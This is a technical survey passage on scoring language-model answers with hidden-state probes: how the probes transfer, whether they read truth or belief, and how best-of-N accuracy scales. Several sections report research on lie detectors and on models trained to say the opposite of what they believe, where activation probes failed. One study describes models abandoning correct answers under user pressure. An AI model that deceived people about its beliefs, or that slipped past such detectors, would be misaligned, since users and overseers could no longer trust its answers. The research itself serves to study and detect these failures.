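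These probes use different activations, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Gulati and Wunder also changed the generators' settings between datasets, using 16-bit weights and a 2,048-token limit on GSM8K but 8-bit weights and a 4,096-token limit on MATH. They note that the losses could come from the change in dataset, precision or token limit. A developer should therefore retest a probe after changing the precision or token limit, even if the questions stay the same.

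A much simpler classifier transferred better, losing at most 0.03 in AUROC in any direction. It used seven features of the solution's text, such as the number of words, lines and digits. After training on GSM8K, it reached an AUROC of 0.772 on MATH for Qwen2.5 and 0.771 for Llama, better than the transferred verdict probes. For Gemma it was slightly worse than the probe (0.801 versus 0.808). Longer solutions may indicate harder problems in both datasets, so these results show little about choosing among solutions to the same problem.

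Removing the influence of such features can make transfer worse. Gulati and Wunder also trained probes after subtracting the part of each activation that a linear fit on the seven features predicted. Suppose one activation rises by 0.2 per line of a GSM8K solution but by 0.5 per line of a MATH solution. A correction fitted on GSM8K subtracts 0.2 per line, so on MATH the activation still rises by 0.3 per line, a trend that was absent from the probe's training data.

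With this correction, the probes trained on GSM8K reached only 0.567 on MATH for Gemma, 0.624 for Qwen2.5 and 0.448 for Llama. The Llama result is below chance, so that probe's ranking was partly reversed. Gulati and Wunder consider their explanation consistent with the results but not proven. One way to test it would be to refit the correction on MATH solutions, which requires no correctness labels because the correction uses only the text features and the activations.

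### When the ranking transfers but the probabilities do not

Xi and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA, with no mathematics. The probe's AUROC was 0.864 on the same generator's solutions to MATH-500, but its ECE there was 0.398, compared with 0.078 or less on all four factual benchmarks.

The generator was right 94.4% of the time in this test and 72.9% of the time on TriviaQA. If the probe's scores were too low throughout, they averaged about 0.55 (0.944 − 0.398). This wouldn't matter for best-of-N selection, but conditional majority voting with a threshold of 0.7 would draw extra samples for many solutions that were already correct.

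A developer could correct the scale with a small number of labelled solutions. If z = w·h + b is the probe's output before the last step, one can fit two numbers, a and c, and use

p = σ(a·z + c)

As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same. This takes far fewer labels than fitting thousands of weights.

The model that Xi and colleagues trained to state the probe's confidence did not have this problem. It was also trained only on TriviaQA, but on MATH-500 its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE of 0.053. A model trained the same way but without the probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.718.

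These AUROCs don't show whether the TriviaQA probe can choose among solutions to the same mathematics problem. On factual questions, the probe's within-question AUROC was much lower on SimpleQA-Verified than on TriviaQA. The AUROC of answer frequency, which involves no training, was also much lower, which suggests that answers to SimpleQA-Verified are harder to rank by any method. Without a probe trained on SimpleQA-Verified, we can't tell how much of the probe's drop is due to its being trained on a different dataset.

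### Choosing solutions on a new task

Ni and colleagues trained ReProbe on mathematics and used it to choose among five sampled plans for each trip, meeting or calendar problem. It raised average accuracy from 12.4% for a single sample to 16.7%, but choosing the plan with the highest probability gave 19.0%. On two sets of general and science questions, with ten samples per question, ReProbe did better than choosing by probability. Across all five tasks, the two methods were about equal, at 47.1% for ReProbe and 47.4% for probability. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, also trained on mathematics, reached 44.8%.

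Solution length may explain part of ReProbe's gain on planning. On trip planning, choosing the solution with the fewest steps was right 23.4% of the time, compared with 17.2% for ReProbe and 8.1% for a single sample. ReProbe's rule of judging a solution by its lowest-scoring step also tends to favour short solutions.

This version of ReProbe reads attention weights and next-token logits instead of hidden states. On the five new tasks, it was much better at finding wrong steps than the generator's own confidence. The area under its precision-recall curve averaged 0.617, compared with 0.418 for the best confidence measure and 0.368 for random scores. Training therefore helped it find wrong steps on new tasks, even though it didn't improve selection on average. Ni and colleagues also found that a probe trained on 2,000 varied questions did better than one trained on 2,000 similar questions.

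Li and Zhu tested HSRM's transfer only within mathematics, training it on GSM8K or MATH-500 and using it to choose among eight solutions to each OlympiadBench problem. With both training sets and all four Qwen3 generators, HSRM was more accurate than the text-based verifier EORM and close to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Li and Zhu conclude that HSRM learned reusable features of good reasoning. However, the transfer test didn't include simple scores such as log-probability, which came close to HSRM on OlympiadBench even when HSRM had been trained on that benchmark.

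### Moving to another generator

The most obvious obstacle to reusing a probe on another generator is that the two models' hidden states may differ in size. Those of Qwen3-1.7B have 2,048 numbers and those of Qwen3-14B have 5,120, so a linear probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other.

Even models of the same size use the positions in their hidden states differently. Suppose a probe has weights (2, −1) and a hidden state is (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. If we swapped the two positions throughout the model, along with all the weights that read or write them, the model would produce exactly the same text, but the hidden state would be (1, 3) and the probe's score would be −1. Nothing in training makes the order of these positions the same in two separately trained models. The same problem affects LiLaVe's decision trees, because they test the values of particular positions.

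Li and Zhu's results on "cross-family generalization" do not contradict this, because they trained a new HSRM for each Llama model. The results show that the training method works on another model family, but not that a scorer trained on one family works on another.

One way around the problem is to run the other generator's solutions through the probe's own model. Piotrowski and colleagues ran solutions by Phi-3.5-mini through Llama 3.1 8B and scored the resulting hidden states with the LiLaVe trained for Llama. The table compares that LiLaVe's AUROC with that of a LiLaVe trained for Phi-3.5-mini.

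| Hidden states read | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic-p2 | Linear equations | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi's | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Llama's | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The averages are almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85. So in mathematics, a different model that only reads the solution can also detect much of what LiLaVe detects, which fits the results of Ashuach and colleagues. This approach also works for closed models, because it needs only their text. But an 8-billion-parameter model has to process every solution, which takes about as much compute as running a reward model of that size.

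Another option is to translate between the two models' hidden states. One could run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M that turns the new model's hidden state h into an approximation of the old model's. The old probe's score would then be

w·(Mh) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + b

If a matrix M translates a new model's hidden states into those of the model a probe was trained on, applying the probe's weights w to the translated states is equivalent to using a linear probe with weights Mᵀw on the new model. Fitting M takes no correctness labels, but if both models have 4,096 numbers per hidden state, M has 16.8 million entries, while a new probe has only 4,097 parameters. Translation therefore makes sense mainly when labels are scarce, and it works only if both models represent correctness in similar ways.

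Retraining a probe is fairly easy if you have labels. LiLaVe needs about 1,000 questions per dataset, and fitting it takes 15 minutes on an ordinary processor once the hidden states are available. HSRM can work with even fewer. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, it selected a correct solution 83.4% of the time after training on 25 problems and 86.2% after training on 500. Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per problem, so the smaller set required generating and checking 1,600 solutions and the larger set 32,000. But the smaller set gave a much weaker ranking, with a within-question AUROC of 0.612 instead of 0.716.

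## Whether a probe reads truth or the model's belief

Training a probe on new labels can adapt it to another task or generator, but the hidden states will still lack anything the generator never learned. Correctness labels record whether answers are true, while the probe's input is a hidden state that the generator computes from its own input, using what it learned in training. If the generator learned something false, its hidden state for the false answer may resemble its hidden state for a true one, so even a probe trained on perfect labels could give the false answer a high score.

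### A misconception among ten samples

Suppose someone asks a generator ten times which planet is the hottest. The answer is Venus, but many people assume it is Mercury, which is closest to the Sun. The generator answers Mercury in eight samples and Venus in two. The table gives invented scores from three probes. For simplicity, each probe gives the same score to every sample with the same answer.

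| Probe | Score for Mercury | Score for Venus | Best-of-10 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads belief (the model believes Mercury) | 0.85 | 0.20 | Mercury | Mercury, 6.8 to 0.4 |
| Reads truth clearly | 0.15 | 0.80 | Venus | Venus, 1.6 to 1.2 |
| Reads truth less clearly | 0.30 | 0.80 | Venus | Mercury, 2.4 to 1.6 |

Mercury has four times as many votes, so Venus wins the weighted vote only if its average score is more than four times as high.

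The belief-reading probe does no worse than majority voting here, because both return Mercury. Alternatively, the model might believe the answer is Venus but usually write Mercury, perhaps because Mercury is the more common answer in its training text. A belief-reading probe and a truth-reading probe would then both choose Venus. A probe that chooses a correct answer that is rare among the samples could therefore be reading either truth or belief.

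### What labels can teach a probe

Take a group of answers with nearly identical hidden states, and let c be the share that are correct. A probe has to give them all about the same score p, so their average cross-entropy loss is

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = c, so the ideal probe outputs the share of correct answers among those with similar hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues prove a version of this result for probes that score each step of a solution.

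Suppose 1,000 training answers have hidden states typical of a firm belief, and 900 of them are correct. If nothing in the hidden states distinguishes the 100 false beliefs, the probe does best by giving each answer a score of 0.9. The probe is then perfectly calibrated, but it scores the false beliefs as highly as the true ones.

Training a probe on correctness labels helps if the model's false beliefs have something in common. Suppose the model is confident in 1,000 answers, and the 100 false ones are all among 200 that follow a stereotype. If the probe can identify those 200 from the hidden states, its best scores are 0.5 for them, since half are false, and 1.0 for the other 800. The probe then corrects a systematic bias even though the model has no doubts. Isolated false beliefs, such as a wrong date for one battle, have no shared pattern for the probe to learn.

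### Errors that the generator repeats

If probes read the model's belief, they should be worse at detecting a wrong answer that the generator gives every time than one it gives only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They used probes to predict which pattern a question's thirty samples would follow. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where one wrong answer dominated.

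These figures measure how well a probe predicts the pattern of answers, not how well it detects errors. They suggest that a consistently wrong answer looks much like a consistently correct one, but this doesn't hold for every task. For the same group of consistently incorrect questions, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias and 0.69 to 0.91 on Math.

Accuracy at selecting the correct answer differs between tasks in a similar way. The table gives percent accuracy on questions where at least half of the thirty samples gave the same wrong answer and at least one gave the correct answer. Majority voting scores zero on these questions.

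| Generator | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, probe | Winobias, random | Winobias, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 20 | 27 | 30 | 70 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 15 | 53 | 20 | 54 |
| Llama3-8b | 18 | 35 | 29 | 65 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 22 | 43 | 15 | 67 |

The probe beats a random pick in every case, so it isn't simply reading which answer the generator gives most often. Its larger gains on Winobias may come from the kind of mistakes the generator makes there. Winobias tests for stereotypes about professions, so many of the mistakes probably share a cause that a probe can learn from labels, while mistakes on TriviaQA mostly involve separate facts.

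The most direct measurement comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each generator's greedy answer to a question and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only errors that varied between samples.

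The table gives AUROCs averaged over four generators (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings.

| Score | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Output probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
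| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Every score does worse on repeated errors. Semantic entropy falls slightly below chance, because a repeated error has no spread while some correct answers vary. The probe holds up best of the scores that use only the generator, so the generator's hidden states contain some sign of these errors. But these AUROCs are pooled across questions, and part of the probe's 0.81 could come from recognizing obscure topics. The probe was also trained specifically on repeated errors, and an ordinary probe trained on a mixture of errors might detect fewer of the repeated ones.

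When all 15 samples give the same wrong answer, no selector can pick the correct one. The result matters for selection when the correct answer appears only with more samples or a higher temperature, and a probe must then pick it over the wrong answer that most samples give.

Larger models still have this problem. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

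### Reading a second model's hidden states

Different models tend to hold different false beliefs. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore also ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × s_generator + λ × s_second

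They chose the weight λ on validation data. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, the probe on the generator's own hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, reached 0.813, and combining the two gave 0.845. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which gives the generator's hidden states no weight, and the AUROC was 0.869.

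If the generator's hidden states clearly encoded which answers are correct, adding a smaller model's hidden states should help little. The results fit better with each model having its own gaps. Using both models requires running every answer through the second one.

### Wrong answers that the model has settled on

Repeated errors in trivia have a counterpart in mathematics. Subhnil and colleagues let two Qwen3 models continue each incorrect solution many times, both from the bare problem and from later steps. They sorted the solutions by how often these continuations reached the correct answer:

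- **Capability gap:** never more than 10% of the time, from the problem or any tested step.
- **Lost at one step:** more than 10% at first, but 10% or less from some step onwards.
- **Near miss:** more than 10% at some point at or after every tested step, including the last.

The confidence probe was trained to predict whether the final answer was correct. It misses an incorrect solution if it gives that solution a score of 0.5 or higher. The table shows the percentage of incorrect solutions it missed.

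| Generator | Capability gap | Lost at one step | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7 | 71.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 81.5 | 46.6 |

Some solutions labeled wrong were right, but correcting the labels lowered the 79.7% figure only to 77.9%. The probe was also well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02. Because correct solutions outnumber incorrect ones, a probe can have a low ECE and still miss most of the errors.

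The probe missed solutions lost at one step, on problems the model was able to solve, about as often as it missed solutions to problems the model lacked the ability to solve. In both cases, by the end of the solution, the model almost never reaches the right answer from where it is. In a near miss, it still sometimes does. So the probe may be detecting whether the model has settled on an answer, which resembles reading belief.

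The hidden states contain more than the confidence probe extracts, and what a probe extracts depends on how it was trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on how often continuations from incorrect solutions succeeded. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the confidence probe scored a solution lost at one step higher than a near miss 76% of the time, while the second probe did so 40% of the time. The second probe also weighted the steps differently and had a different training schedule, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

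### A score that rises on wrong answers

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked a probe's score through a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, and Tran trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether each answer was correct. The user then asked again, agreed, or proposed a right or wrong answer, and Tran scored the model's next reply with the same probe.

When the user merely asked again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong. A probe that reads truth should have scored them about as low as before, but their average score rose by 0.38. The rise was just as large when the model repeated its answer word for word. The score rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

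Only the rise in score on wrong answers is evidence against the probe reading truth, because the score of a probe that reads truth would also rise and fall in the other two cases. Tran concludes that the score follows the answer the model keeps.

These scores came from questions used to train the probe, which could have made the first scores for wrong answers artificially low. On held-out questions, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched that rise. The score rose by 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. But the effect isn't general. The score barely changed for Qwen2-7B and fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed.

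A model's outputs can signal doubt about an answer that it gives every time. When Tran let the model abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, compared with 62% of the answers that had stayed correct.

Tran's result doesn't directly concern selection, because best-of-N samples don't usually include a user who asks again. But long solutions often restate their answer. If repetition alone raises a probe's score, a solution that states a wrong answer three times could beat one that states the right answer once, though nobody seems to have tested this.

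### Mistakes planted in the context

Probes can also detect errors that a model's outputs barely reveal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large or off by one. A linear probe separated corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC of at least 0.985 for every model. The best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69.

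The models stated almost only extreme confidence values, and their answers were wrong about equally often whether stated confidence was high or low. The probe also worked on kinds of error left out of its training, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case.

But Goel and colleagues inserted these errors themselves, using values that contradicted numbers elsewhere in the problem. A model could therefore notice the contradiction without knowing any fact that it would otherwise get wrong. A misconception about Mercury and Venus creates no such contradiction. The study is good evidence that hidden states carry information missing from stated confidence, but it doesn't show that a probe can identify the correct answer when the model believes a wrong one.

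The same probe also failed to predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Models sometimes recover from an error in their context, so detecting the error isn't enough to predict the outcome.

Goel and colleagues used the probe to choose among sampled next steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four final answers and made no correct answers wrong, but four corrections are too few to show how well the method works.

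### Finding truth without labels

All the probes so far learned from labels, and labels contain only what the people or programs that wrote them know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this limit with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a linear probe so that its scores for the two texts behave like probabilities. If p⁺ is the score for "Yes" and p⁻ the score for "No", the loss for one question is

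(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second term penalizes indecision, since without it a score of 0.5 for everything would give a loss of zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS was often accurate, even with few unlabelled pairs. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the hidden states and easy to find. However, CCS doesn't determine which of its two classes means "true", so they chose the assignment that gave an accuracy above 50%.

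Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an odd number of words, a probe can give "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. With word count as the property, this probe answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" because each has three words.

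The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. In one, they asked Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs its probe distinguished the two words perfectly.

In a more realistic test, the prompt gave the opinion of a character, Alice, who was right no more often than chance. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion in several sentences. In a third test, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on the questions those views affected.

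Labels remove the simplest form of this problem, because a random word doesn't predict whether an answer is correct. But a probe can still rely on features that usually agree with the truth, such as what most people believe or what the model itself believes. It can then do well on the dataset it was trained on and worse on others. Orgad and colleagues cite several studies that found this pattern, including one by Levinstein and Herrmann in which accuracy fell on new data but stayed above chance.

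Defenders of truth probes reply that varied training data can rule out many of the alternatives. For example, Bürger and colleagues added negated statements, which separates truth from the effect of the word "not". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some support by finding that a direction marking what people believed in a past era is nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the two signals are largely distinct. It also warns that truth probes may follow coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

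A method without labels would face a further difficulty in choosing among samples, because the most prominent difference between two samples may well be their length or format.

### What counts as a belief

Whether a probe reads belief depends partly on what the word means, and researchers use at least three definitions.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the position it takes consistently, over five samples, when it acts as a normal assistant with no reason to lie. By this standard, a model that answers Caerleon 29 times out of 30 probably believes the answer is Caerleon, in which case a probe that picks Blaenavon is reading something other than the model's belief.

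Gekhman and colleagues instead measure hidden knowledge by how well a score computed from the model's hidden states ranks the answers. By this standard, the same model could count as knowing that Blaenavon is correct.

A third approach is to test whether the model also uses the belief in other tasks. A model that believes Mercury is the hottest planet should also answer that a spacecraft would need more protection from heat there than on Venus. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, checked the beliefs in their written reasoning, and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

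*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a probe reading taken later shows what the model favours at that time, not what it believed earlier. This could also explain Tran's result, since asking again may change the model's state rather than reveal a fixed belief.

### Three targets and how to separate them

A probe's score could reflect what is true, what the model believes, or what the model is likely to say. On most questions that a model answers correctly, all three agree, so a test to distinguish them has to use cases where at least two differ.

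| Pair | Test | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| True or believed | Score the correct answer and a wrong one that the model gives consistently, in several wordings and related tasks | A truth-reading probe ranks the correct answer higher, a belief-reading one the wrong answer |
| Believed or likely to be said | Tell the model to play a character who denies something it normally gets right | A belief-reading probe still favours the model's usual answer, a likelihood-reading one the character's |
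| True or likely to be said | Compare correct and wrong answers that the generator was equally likely to write | A likelihood-reading probe ranks them at chance, a truth-reading one does better |

The first test is the most relevant to selection, and few studies have run it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards every question that the model normally gets wrong, so truth and belief always agree in its data. Gekhman and colleagues came closer by adding the true answer to lists of samples that were all wrong. Their probe ranked the true answer first on about one in eight of these questions, but they didn't check how firmly the model believed the wrong answers.

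For the second test, the training data needs cases where what the model believes differs from what it says. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if a probe trains only on contexts where the model tells the truth, the correct answer and the model's output always match, so the data doesn't determine which one the probe should follow. In its experiments, such probes read the correct answer at middle layers but reversed at later ones. The choice of layer makes little difference to ordinary error detection, but it could therefore determine what a probe reads when the model is lying.

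Even probes designed to detect lies work poorly here. All four of Cooney's detectors worked better on more capable models across the 31 models that prompts had led to lie, but both activation probes did much worse on the 13 specially trained models. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

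One of Tran's experiments is relevant to the third pair. The user proposed a wrong answer, which made the model more likely to give that answer. The probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while P(True)'s rose from 0.852 to 0.862. So what the model had been led to say affected the probe much more than it affected P(True). But the user's suggestion may also have changed the model's belief, so the experiment doesn't fully separate likelihood from belief. Comparing answers that the model is equally likely to give would avoid this problem.

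A probe that reads the model's belief can still help with selection when the model believes the right answer but often writes another. On a shared misconception, both the probe and majority voting fail, and correcting the answer requires information from outside the generator, such as from a second model or a document. When Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence containing the correct answer, they corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors, compared with at most 12% when the sentence lacked the answer.

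## How accuracy changes as more answers are sampled

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it also adds wrong answers that the probe might score highest. With two samples, a probe improves accuracy if it ranks answers to the same question better than chance. With many samples, the result depends only on the answers with the highest scores, and a probe that improved accuracy with few samples can do worse than a random pick. In published tests, accuracy with trained probes has mostly levelled off as more answers were sampled, while accuracy with some reward models and an untrained hidden-state score has fallen.

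### Two samples

Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and let A be the probe's within-question AUROC. Two independent samples are both correct with probability p², and then any choice is right. With probability 2p(1 − p) exactly one is correct, and the probe picks it with probability A. The accuracy of best-of-2 selection is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)A

For p = 0.4, accuracy is 0.40 at A = 0.5, 0.472 at A = 0.65 and 0.592 at A = 0.9. Oracle accuracy is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

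With two samples, the probe improves on the single-sample accuracy p by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the probability that it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. An oracle would gain p(1 − p), so the probe achieves a fraction 2A − 1 of the oracle's gain, or 30% at A = 0.65. The gain is largest for questions that the generator gets right half the time. Majority voting gains nothing from two samples, because they either agree or tie.

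### One mistake with a high score

With more samples, a single mistake can spoil the selection. *V-STaR* (2024) gives a formula for best-of-k accuracy at every k, using one pool of N scored samples. Rank the samples from the highest score (i = 0) to the lowest, and let α_i be 1 if sample i is correct and 0 if not. A random subset of k samples returns sample i if it contains i and draws its other k − 1 members from the N − i − 1 samples ranked below. The accuracy is

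Σ α_i × C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n.

In the divisor example, the wrong answer 30 ranks first, the four correct samples come next, and the five samples that answered 6 come last. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Samples drawn (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k accuracy (%) | 40 | 58 | 62 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

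Selection fails whenever the subset includes the answer 30, which happens with probability k/10. Beyond three samples, this risk outweighs the benefit of having more correct answers to choose from.

### The top of the score range

The pool in this example is fixed, whereas a generator can keep producing new answers, including correct ones with even higher scores. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the exact accuracy of best-of-N selection on a question when the samples are independent:

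P_N = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Y is the score of a random correct sample, H(y) is the share of all samples that score below y, and E is the average over Y. Any of the N samples can be the one returned. For the selection to be correct, that sample must be correct and the other N − 1 must score lower. For N = 2, the formula reduces to the one above.

When N is large, H(y)^(N−1) is close to zero unless y is near the top of the range. A sample that outscores 90% of the others has only a 0.1% chance of beating 63 of them. Accuracy therefore tends to the share of correct answers among the highest scores. If correct answers are r times as dense there as incorrect ones, relative to their numbers, the limit is

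pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and r = 0.5, this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, below the 0.40 of a random pick.

Within-question AUROC doesn't determine this limit. Two hypothetical probes give only low, medium or high scores, and a program breaks ties at random.

| Probe | Answers | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | Correct | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| | Incorrect | 60 | 20 | 20 |
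| Probe 2 | Correct | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| | Incorrect | 10 | 80 | 10 |

Both have a within-question AUROC of 0.68. For p = 0.4, best-of-N accuracy in percent is:

| N | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 47.2 | 64.2 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 36.8 | 76.2 | 98.3 |
| 16 | 27.9 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 25.2 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

The two probes are equally accurate with two samples, but Probe 1's accuracy then declines because wrong answers get high scores twice as often as correct ones. A less greedy rule, such as picking at random among all answers with a medium or high score, would avoid the decline. With Probe 1, this rule's accuracy approaches 60% as the number of samples N grows, since 36% of all samples are correct and have a medium or high score, while 24% are incorrect and have one. Iyengar proves that accuracy under this kind of rule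 never falls as N grows.

### Rare correct answers

The limit also shows why hard questions need a much better probe. To be right half the time with many samples, a probe needs r = (1 − p)/p, which is 1.5 when p = 0.4 and 99 when p = 0.01.

The same problem affects a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of the incorrect ones. If 40% of the samples are correct, only 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, but that share rises to 66% if 1% of the samples are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in practice. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed the verifier, the more often that answer was wrong.

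*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much verifier errors reduce accuracy. It takes a perfect verifier's verdicts on a small model's GSM8K solutions, flips some at random, and uses the resulting verdicts to select among 32 samples. A single sample is correct 20.9% of the time, and majority voting is correct 45.5% of the time.

| Verdicts flipped | Best-of-32 accuracy (%) |
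|---|---|
| None | 77.2 |
| 10% | 53.1 |
| 30% | 28.7 |
| 50% | 21.1 |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time loses 24 points. If only one of the 32 samples is correct, about three of the 31 wrong ones pass on average, and picking at random among the samples that pass would return the correct answer only 27% of the time. With 30% of its verdicts flipped, the verifier still beats a random pick but does much worse than voting.

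### What majority voting tends to

In majority voting, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator gives that answer as the number of samples grows. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of the correct answer outvoting a wrong one tends to 1 if the generator gives the correct answer more often, to 0 if it gives the wrong one more often, and to 1/2 if it gives both equally often.

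As more answers are sampled, the accuracy of voting over a dataset approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar found that voting accuracy stayed near 43% while oracle accuracy rose to 98%.

Average accuracy can be misleading because problems differ in difficulty. The same model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include a correct solution 96% of the time (1 − 0.73^10). They actually do so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

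Accuracy can also level off when a reward model selects the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), majority voting, best-of-N selection with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores all stopped improving by about 100 samples, far below oracle accuracy. The limit formula suggests that this happens with an imperfect scorer because extra samples cannot raise the share of the highest-scoring answers that are correct.

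### Measured curves

Guo and colleagues report that SWIFT's accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples. Their tables support this on average. Across the 15 combinations of generator and dataset that remain when CoinFlip is excluded, SWIFT's average accuracy is 69.8% with four samples, 75.9% with 16 and 77.4% with 64.

Individual results are less regular. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy goes from 90.6% to 89.6% and back to 90.6% as the number of samples grows. On MATH with Llama-3.2-3B, it falls from 54.6% with 16 samples to 53.6% with 64. Each drop is only five of 500 questions, so neither is good evidence of a real decline. But the gains do shrink, from 6.1 points for the first fourfold increase in samples to 1.5 for the second.

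Some of the reward models in the same tables behave much more like Probe 1. The table gives accuracy in percent for solutions by Ministral-8B.

| Dataset | Scorer | 1 sample | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | SWIFT | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| | Starling-7B | 51.0 | 53.8 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | SWIFT | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| | UltraRM-13B | 56.6 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
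| | Eurus-7B | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 56.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

Choosing answers with Starling-7B or UltraRM-13B raises accuracy with four samples but lowers it with 64. Eurus-7B lowers accuracy from the start. If all the questions were equally hard and 64 samples were enough to reach the limit, its accuracy of 27.2% would mean r ≈ 0.29, so a correct answer would be less than a third as likely as an incorrect one to get one of its highest scores. Training Eurus-7B on the generator's own solutions removed nearly all of the decline. SWIFT is also trained on its generator's solutions, which may be why it avoids the decline.

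LiLaVe's results are less favourable, since best-of-N selection fell behind plain voting as the number of samples grew. This could happen without a drop in best-of-N accuracy, because voting can keep improving after best-of-N selection levels off. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest false positives as the cause, since more samples raise the chance of drawing a wrong solution that LiLaVe scores highly. They cite an early example from 2021, in which the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' trained scorer rose with more samples and then fell somewhat.

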